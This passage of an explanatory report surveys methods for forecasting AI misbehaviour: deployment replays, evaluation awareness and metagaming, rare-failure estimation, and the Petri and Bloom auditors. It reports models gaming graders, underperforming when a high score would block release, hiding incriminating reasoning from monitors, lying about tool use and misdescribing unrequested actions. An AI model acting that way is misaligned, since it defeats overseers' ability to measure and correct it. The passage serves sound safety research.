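where $K$ is the number of replies flagged after release and $N$ is the number examined. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study doesn't show that it beats assuming no change.

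That average depends heavily on two categories, because the score weights common misbehaviour much more heavily than rare misbehaviour. Simulation did far better on lying about tools, which had tripled, and far worse on fabricated facts. It would have been ahead if fabricated facts were excluded, and well behind if lying about tools were excluded.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better where rates changed most. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need a warning about these categories, but nobody knows before the release which ones they will be.

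OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved, were a weaker guide to these large changes. Of 13 large changes in forbidden content over three releases, simulation predicted the direction of 12 correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where every model had a perfect score even though the real rate changed by a factor of between 2.5 and 18.

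The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts weakens the evidence somewhat. The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, and these did not significantly beat either of the other two methods. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before they looked at the results. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the other methods. With those corrections, the new forecasts narrowly beat the difficult prompts ($p = 0.047$), but Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat this as confirmation, since they made the corrections after seeing the results.

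An accurate forecast also doesn't mean the judge is right, since a judge that misses most lies will miss them both in the replay and after release. The actual judge flagged only 3.7 replies per 100,000 for self-harm, so two false alarms per 100,000 would account for more than half of the flags.

### A browser used as a calculator

The replay can show a kind of misbehaviour that the old conversations did not contain, because the new model writes the reply. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes did a calculation by typing the sum into its web browser tool, and behaved as though it had looked something up. The researchers call this calculator hacking. They ran their auditor on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 after the model was in use, and found that the auditor would have caught the problem before the real release.

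For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. To work out what this rules out, they assumed that there are at most ten new kinds and that the auditor notices any kind that appears at least ten times. A kind that would appear 20 times on average has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search therefore rules out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 20 in 700,000 conversations, or 2.9 in 100,000. This limit is nearly seven times the one from the $3/n$ rule, which is for a tester who recognises the first case.

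The only evidence that the auditor can detect misaligned behaviour is that it found calculator hacking, the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of these models. An auditor could find something that common and still miss ten cases among 700,000 conversations.

Calculator hacking also produced the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 in 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations from the product. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the rates in the product had to come from the replay itself. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

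The researchers suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, a safety report from April 2026, had already called the method experimental and warned of significant biases. By July, the typical mismatch between a replay and the product was down to a factor of 1.2, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

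For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations twice, once with the new model and once with GPT-5.5 itself, so that a fault affecting both replays equally would cancel out. The comparison predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only statistically significant changes, by a test that would wrongly flag about one in ten unchanged categories. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

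### Models that recognise a test

A low rate of misbehaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model had evaluation awareness, meaning that it knew it was being tested. After OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception, the share of tests in which o3 acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the company warned that o3 might also have become better at recognising tests.

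Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test or real use. They also had a monitor search the chain of thought for explicit statements that someone was testing the model's alignment. A second monitor looked for any reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight. The scheming tests in the table look for deception and sabotage, and the reward-hacking tests give the model a chance to cheat.

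| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics contest) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

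The separate copy seemed to identify most tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model can recognise a test from its format without reasoning about being tested while it works. Nearly every mathematics problem looked like a test, but GPT-5.2 considered grading or oversight in only 1.5% of them. Most of the 26.8% for scheming comes from one large group of tasks about sabotaging a safety evaluation. In eight of the fifteen groups of scheming tests, the monitor found no explicit mention of an alignment test.

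The replayed conversations closely resemble real use on all three measures, but this comparison has two gaps. The researchers replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, whereas in a forecast the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might notice their style. The two measures based on reasoning also count only what the model writes down.

### How reasoning about tests grows in training

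In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked at where such reasoning comes from. They borrow the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. In a model, it means reasoning about rewards, graders or monitors that are not part of the task as described. For example, a model with an impossible programming task may wonder whether hidden tests will catch its workaround. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, and its guesses about the grader may be wrong.

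The study, which OpenAI published on its alignment blog, followed o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. Over this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. Metagaming also rose in tasks where reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the trend.

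The model's incentives also affected how much it reasoned about evaluation. In one test, the researchers told the model that a high score would block its release, and in a variant they said a low score would. This reasoning grew during training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose.

Later safety training had mixed effects. On the impossible programming task, the share of runs with metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test that gave the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the model in this last test had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

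Replaying real conversations avoids prompts that look like a test, without having to remove metagaming from the model. Replaying them does not help if the model behaves well only when it thinks someone may be watching, because it could also think so during real use. Human reviewers of real ChatGPT replies confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of them.

### Tools that have to be simulated

Replaying a coding session is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools to read files, run programs or contact other computers, and the files and services have changed by the time of the replay. Connecting an untested model to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

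Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could look up the tools' responses from the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, search a database of past tool responses, and read from some network services without changing anything.

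To test realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had all the extra information. The judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still detect differences. The simulator also has less information to work from when the new model behaves very differently from the old one, which is when a developer would most want a reliable result.

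Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used this method to compare it with GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, though nearly always in minor ways. For example, it sometimes changed code when the user had only asked a question. About 0.01% of each model's sessions contained misbehaviour at the second-highest severity level, and none reached the highest.

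OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A judge that relies on that reasoning could raise fewer flags even if Astra's behaviour had not improved.

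### Public conversations for outside testers

People outside OpenAI can't replay its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish what they wrote. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these chats with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates in ChatGPT.

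Replaying the old WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use. In Williams and colleagues' tests on three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

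Some forecasts were much less accurate than the average. About 95% of Sheahan and Carroll's estimates fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so an estimate of 10 in 100,000 could easily mean a real rate of 1 or 100. Their errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two thirds of the chats in the sample have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

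Outsiders usually can't see the chain of thought either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without using a list of categories. Eleven of the 15 models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic program that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also shows up in dangerous situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts. If the second explanation is right, we can learn little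 from the agreement about serious but rare misbehaviour.

The judge may also have been biased towards OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 left the order almost unchanged, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

### Conversations where the user became unhappy

Some mistakes show up only after the user responds. In one real conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and the model wrote code that deleted entire rows. The user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. A judge that saw only the request and the code might have found nothing wrong.

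In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used such reactions to find problems that nobody had thought to look for. AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then assessed whether the model had caused it. Another step grouped the problems by theme. Conversations where the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave.

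In another case, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where it had been centred. The model named a different, weaker earthquake from an outdated source. When the user objected, it denied that there had been any recent earthquake in the area. In another conversation, the model promised to work in the background and deliver a result later, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. The judges also found known differences between models without being told about them, such as GPT-5's tone being less friendly than GPT-4o's.

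More capable models were better judges. On a test set that human experts had labeled, GPT-5 found more of the real problems than o3 or the older o1, and its severity ratings were closer to the experts'.

A user's worsening mood helps a judge decide where to look, but most violations may be in other conversations. If moods worsen in a tenth of conversations, and those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would include only about 18% of the conversations with violations. A user who believes a false answer, or enjoys being flattered, may stay cheerful. The method also needs the user's reaction, so a developer can apply it only to a model that people are already using. Deployment simulation works before release, but it deletes the later messages in which that reaction would appear.

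### What a replay leaves out

Deployment simulation covers one reply at a time. A model that is slightly too agreeable might do no visible harm in a single reply but encourage a delusion over fifty replies. The researchers tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, though they describe those experiments as preliminary. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI separately tested longer conversations about mental health, using programs to simulate users who put pressure on the model.

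The conversations may also change once the new model is out. Users ask a more capable model to do harder things, and a new tool leads to requests that no old conversation contains. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour also varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Because of this variation, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may have caused some of it. They also warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

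Replays can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. The researchers suggest that future versions could oversample conversations likely to cause misbehaviour and then correct for the bias. They add that this would not be enough if a new tool created a danger that the old conversations don't trigger, so developers also need other methods aimed at rare risks.

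Malicious users are also poorly represented. The old conversations include some attacks, but the attackers were responding to the old model. In a replay, the new model answers one message and the exchange stops, so no attacker can read the answer and try something else. People planning serious harm may be more likely to refuse permission to use their data or to choose temporary chats, which would leave them out of the sample. The sample can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

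OpenAI therefore says that deployment simulation supplements adversarial tests, red teaming and targeted studies of rare risks rather than replacing them. Before releasing GPT-5.6, the company also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

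## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI's replays of old conversations cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and a test of $n$ samples with no failures gives only an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. A red team may find a rarer failure, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), such a search shows "where and how a model fails" without estimating the probability.

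Several groups have tried to estimate the probability of rare failures without testing millions of inputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured how close a model came to failing on each test question, then used the questions where it came closest to forecast failures across many more questions.

### A probability for every question

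A chatbot that refuses a question once may answer it on the thousandth try, because it picks its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 313 forbidden questions without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the questions. When it picked words partly at random and answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

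A program judged these replies, so some of the hits could be rare false alarms, as in a Best-of-N attack. If the program errs about equally often on both models' refusals, Olmo's much lower figure suggests that false alarms don't explain most of Llama's 74%.

Jones and colleagues call the share of replies that show a given bad behaviour the question's elicitation probability:

$$p(x) = \Pr_{o \sim f(x)}\big[B(o) = 1\big].$$

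Here $o$ is a random reply from the model $f$ to the question $x$, and $B(o)$ is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

A developer can calculate some of these probabilities without seeing the bad reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.05, the sentence has a probability of about one in ten trillion. Nobody could measure that by waiting for the sentence to appear, but one pass of the model over the text gives all ten token probabilities.

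Jones and colleagues chose one sentence for each dangerous substance and calculated the probability of that exact sentence, so a reply with the same information in a different order did not count. In some tests they instead used the probability of a single revealing keyword, given the words before it. Those probabilities are higher, but using them assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply.

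If users send $n$ questions, the most dangerous of them has the probability

$$\max_{i \le n}\, p(x_i).$$

With $n = 1$ this is an ordinary random test. As $n$ grows, the result approaches the worst loss among all the questions users would send, so the forecast lies between the average and the worst loss. Small probabilities can also add up to a large risk. If each of 100,000 questions has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, along with the share of questions whose probability of a bad reply exceeds a threshold.

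### A line through the ten highest scores

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years from a much shorter record. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assumed the one called Gumbel. They first turned each probability into a score,

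$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit. If the Gumbel pattern holds, the share $S(\psi)$ of questions that score above $\psi$ satisfies

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

for high scores, which is a straight line with a negative slope $a$. To forecast the score that one question in $n$ exceeds, set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

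(Jones and colleagues print this last formula with the wrong sign before $b$.) The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests 1,000 questions. The most dangerous has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the tenth most dangerous $10^{-8}$, and all ten scores lie on a line. About one question in 1,000 is as dangerous as the first, and about one in 100 is as dangerous as the tenth. The line through them has $a \approx -8.0$ and $b \approx -27.9$. For 100,000 questions, the formula gives

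$$Q(100{,}000) \approx -\frac{11.5 - 27.9}{-8.0} \approx -2.05,$$

and turning that score back into a probability gives about 0.0004. The most dangerous of 100,000 questions would therefore draw out the bad reply about once in 2,400 tries, although the developer never saw it and the worst test question would produce it only once in a million.

In powers of ten, the exponent went from −8 at one question in 100 to −6 at one in 1,000, shrinking to three quarters of its size. Each further tenfold increase in questions shrinks it by the same factor, to −4.5 and then to about −3.4.

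Small chance differences in the test can change such a forecast a lot. If the most dangerous of the 1,000 questions had a probability of three in a million instead of one in a million, and the line were tilted to match, the forecast for 100,000 questions would be about six times as high.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 questions. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to make forecasts, which they compared with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

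Another experiment tested for misaligned choices. Claude wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a model into a sales assistant or a medical adviser. With each prompt in place, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a shutdown that an update required. The system prompts were the inputs that varied, and none were written to provoke misaligned choices.

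The table gives the typical error as a factor, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low. For comparison, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores in a test instead of fitting a line to the highest ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Share of questions above a threshold for the harmful keyword | 6 | 4,500 |
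| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 19 | 330 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of system prompts above a threshold for a misaligned choice | 11 | 12,500 |

The line did better than the bell curve in every row. In the first row, its forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. But an error by a factor of 47 is still large. The small errors in the fourth row are less impressive, because a probability already close to 1 has little room to rise. The line was off by a factor of about 1.5 on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

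Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten. That figure is for forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000; across all the sizes Jones and colleagues tried, it was 72%.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer would want to know. The researchers sampled hundreds of replies to each of 10,000 questions from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply that contained the relevant keyword, regardless of its wording. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the test would stay the highest gave estimates that were off by a factor of about 3.

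The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend a fixed budget, which can buy many questions from a cheap attacking model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of a hundred, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

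These tests extended forecasts to at most about a thousand times as many questions as the line was fitted on. Jones and colleagues argue that billions of questions would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 questions to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and the ten scores used to fit the line span only a factor of ten.

### Questions that the test did not represent

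The forecast assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. This held in Anthropic's main experiment because the same model with the same instructions wrote both sets. It may not hold when a person changes approach after a refusal. In the public test of Anthropic's filter, for example, attackers got through all the questions only in the last two days. A forecast fitted to the first day's failures would have applied only to attempts like those made that day. Jones and colleagues say they did not study such shifts, and suggest recalculating the forecasts while a model is in use.

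Just rewording a question can make a harmful reply much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their forbidden questions 25 times each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst of the 25 rewordings raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful reply from 0.0002 to 0.45.

Angell and colleagues nevertheless found that their estimates for 30% of the rewordings accurately predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. This test was easier than it sounds, because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original question had versions in both sets, and the second set was little more than twice the size of the first.

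The forecast can fail even if users keep sending the same kinds of messages. Suppose one in 100,000 messages to the railway's chatbot is about a shared booking, and only those messages come close to causing a leak. A test of 1,000 messages has a 1% chance of including one, while a million messages from the same passengers would include about ten. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores will come from messages about things like refunds and bicycles, and the line through them will contain no information about the leak.

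Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real WildChat messages labeled as toxic. The score was the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast of the highest score was too low. In one example, chosen for its large error, they fitted a line on 250 messages and applied it to 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although the second set was only eight times as large.

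Their analysis also explains why Anthropic's forecasts were more often too high. For every model, the usual way of placing the top scores on the plot makes the line too steep on average, which pushes the forecast up. A curved tail can push the forecast either way, and a kind of input missing from the test pushes it down. Anthropic's questions may have been uniform enough to mostly avoid this last problem, but real users write about a wider range of things.

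Schwarzer and Niekum proposed changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, used the test to forecast the deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. They allowed each score to change only in the safer direction, so that the model could not become more predictable by becoming worse. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error on new inputs fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary training to reduce the risk. The large set has to include the rare kinds of input, though, so a developer who has never collected a message about shared bookings could not train on one.

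### Correcting for the bias of a search

An older approach starts with a search and corrects for its bias afterwards. Statisticians call it importance sampling. A tester draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that she has tilted towards failures, and gives each failure a weight that reflects how much less common it is under the ordinary distribution $D$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } x]\right].$$

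The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 when the model fails and 0 when it doesn't. Return to the chatbot that leaks an address once in a million messages, and suppose now that one message in 10,000 concerns a shared booking and that one in 100 of those causes the leak. The red teamer draws 10,000 messages about shared bookings, in the proportions in which passengers send them, and gets about 100 leaks. Each of these messages is 10,000 times as common in her test as in ordinary use, so she gives it a weight of 1/10,000. Her estimate is

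$$\frac{100}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Searching alone would have shown her only that the leak exists, and with ordinary sampling she would have needed millions of messages to estimate how common it is. With the weights, she can estimate the frequency from the search. But she has to know how common shared bookings are, and her distribution has to include every kind of failing input. If the chatbot also leaks addresses in replies about lost luggage, her estimate misses those leaks.

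Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on small models at the Alignment Research Center. They estimated how often a model would choose a particular token as the most likely next one, given random inputs from a known distribution. The true rates lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used search methods to find inputs that produced the token, then weighted the results to correct for the search.

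Angell and colleagues applied the same idea to replies instead of questions. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A harmful reply with a probability of one in 100 from the unsafe version and one in a million from the original would count as 1/10,000 of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling's estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

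The researchers checked these estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies to each question, but that is too few to confirm a probability far below one in 10,000. For one question they estimated a probability of five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible number of replies. Their method also needs access to the model's internals, and a judge that mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones would distort the estimates.

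Later methods try to relax some of these requirements. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without the unsafe version. They sample from the original model and, while it writes, shift effort towards the unfinished replies that look most likely to end in the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes a method that doesn't need access to a model's internals, tested on ten open models and two leading commercial ones. The method found prompts that made the models use extreme amounts of computing resources and estimated how common such prompts are. The researchers defined the reference distribution of prompts for this estimate, so it would match the rate in real use only if users' prompts were similar.

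### Estimates that need no failing example

Importance sampling works only if the search finds some failures. Wu and Hilton therefore also tested methods that extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally before producing an output. One of these methods splits the activations for each input into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, so a thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did.

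Importance sampling was the more accurate approach overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still argued for new methods that don't depend on finding a failure. For the model that misbehaves only when the hash of its input begins with eighty zeros, anyone who understood the mechanism could calculate that the probability is $2^{-80}$ without finding a failing input.

Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may never imitate it convincingly, but a method that examines the model's internals might detect that a trigger exists. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* lists deceptive models as one reason for the research. With a reliable estimate, a developer could also train a model to lower its estimated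 probability of failure without having found an input that makes it fail.

The comparison between the two approaches is less settled than Wu and Hilton's result suggests. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest tokens and so estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring they adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer who needs an estimate doesn't have. The activation method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats the two parts as independent when they are not.

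Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on activations, but approaches the failure in stages. If $s$ measures how strongly the activations favour the target token, and $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ are rising levels of which the last means failure, then

$$\Pr[s \ge L_K] = \Pr[s \ge L_1] \times \Pr[s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1] \times \cdots \times \Pr[s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1}].$$

The method splits a chance of one in a million into six steps, each with a chance of one in ten. At each step, it discards the activations below the new level, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. The variations follow a distribution fitted to the model's normal activations, so errors in that distribution cause errors in the estimate.

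When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method did better than the older activation method on models with one and four layers and roughly the same on a model with two. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it mostly overestimated. A developer worried about a catastrophe might prefer that bias, but would get more false alarms. These activation experiments all used models with at most four layers and considered only a single output token, whereas a chatbot that waits for 2032 would have many more layers and could fail over the course of a long reply.

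## Automated auditors that invent situations and score the behaviour

The methods for estimating rare failures need a predefined failure, such as a particular sentence or token. A developer may have a vaguer worry, such as what a model would do if it found evidence of fraud while working unsupervised at a company. To test this by hand, the developer has to write the company's emails, build the model's tools, hold the conversation and read a long transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source program that uses language models to do most of this work. One model, the auditor, invents the situation and looks for bad behaviour, and another judges the result, so a single run includes both the search and the judging.

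### From a paragraph to a scored transcript

A person starts by writing a seed instruction, often a short paragraph. In one of Anthropic's examples, the auditor plays a partner at a wealth management firm who wants portfolio advice. The client files include a notice that an update tomorrow will make the target model favour high-risk investments for every client, to raise fees. The target can use the files and has no reason to think anyone is watching. The scenario tests whether the target tries to protect its current goals.

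The auditor writes the target's system prompt, makes up the tools and sends messages as the user. When the target opens a file, the auditor invents the contents. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. It can also write the first words of the target's reply and let the target continue.

The judge model then collects quotations from the transcript, writes a summary based on them and gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user or self-preservation. The judge made up substantially fewer details when it collected the quotations first. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the most worrying ones. An experiment that Anthropic had once spent more than an afternoon building by hand took about 15 minutes to rebuild with Petri.

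People still have to supply most of the ideas. Models were good at producing variations on a seed but poor at inventing realistic scenarios from nothing, so Petri mostly tests variations on situations that somebody has already imagined. The auditor can also spoil a test by leading the model too strongly. Anthropic wanted to see whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, but the auditor sometimes asked, "Are there any authorities that should know?" A model that then contacted the authorities might have done so only because of the question.

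### Fourteen models and 111 instructions

In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied as the safest on most dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates.

The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Each score is an average over all the seeds, and most seeds aren't designed to bring out the behaviour it measures. If Anthropic added fifty seeds about deception, every model's deception score would probably rise, even though no model had changed.

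Petri was more informative when researchers read the transcripts and followed up on them. Several models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing, so the researchers varied the scenario one feature at a time. Models were more likely to contact outsiders when told to act independently, and less likely when the company's leaders seemed uninvolved. Some also tried to report conduct that the documents described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly responding to how the story was structured. A whistleblowing score alone would not have shown this, because a model that reports fraud could receive the same score as one that reports sugar in candy.

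Anthropic checked the judges mainly by comparing them with one another. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, its two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. Among the auditors, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts. Averaging over 25 combinations of auditor and judge reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but it can't remove a mistake that all five models share.

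Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the collection to 181 seeds, including some about collusion between AI agents. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users, often because, in the transcripts, it took actions that nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when the user asked. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders will regard its results as neutral.

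### One behaviour in many scenarios

Petri is good at finding examples of a behaviour, but a developer who has found one will want to know how common the behaviour is. Anthropic released a second program, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), to measure this. The researcher describes one behaviour. A model works out what the description covers, invents many scenarios that might elicit the behaviour, and plays the user and the tools in each. A judge scores every transcript from 1 to 10, and the program reports the share that score at least 7.

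Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, including sabotage when instructed and encouragement of users' delusions. They ran 100 scenarios for each model and behaviour, and repeated this three times. To check the judge model, they labeled 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their labels, the highest of the models they tried, though they had refined the judging instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes.

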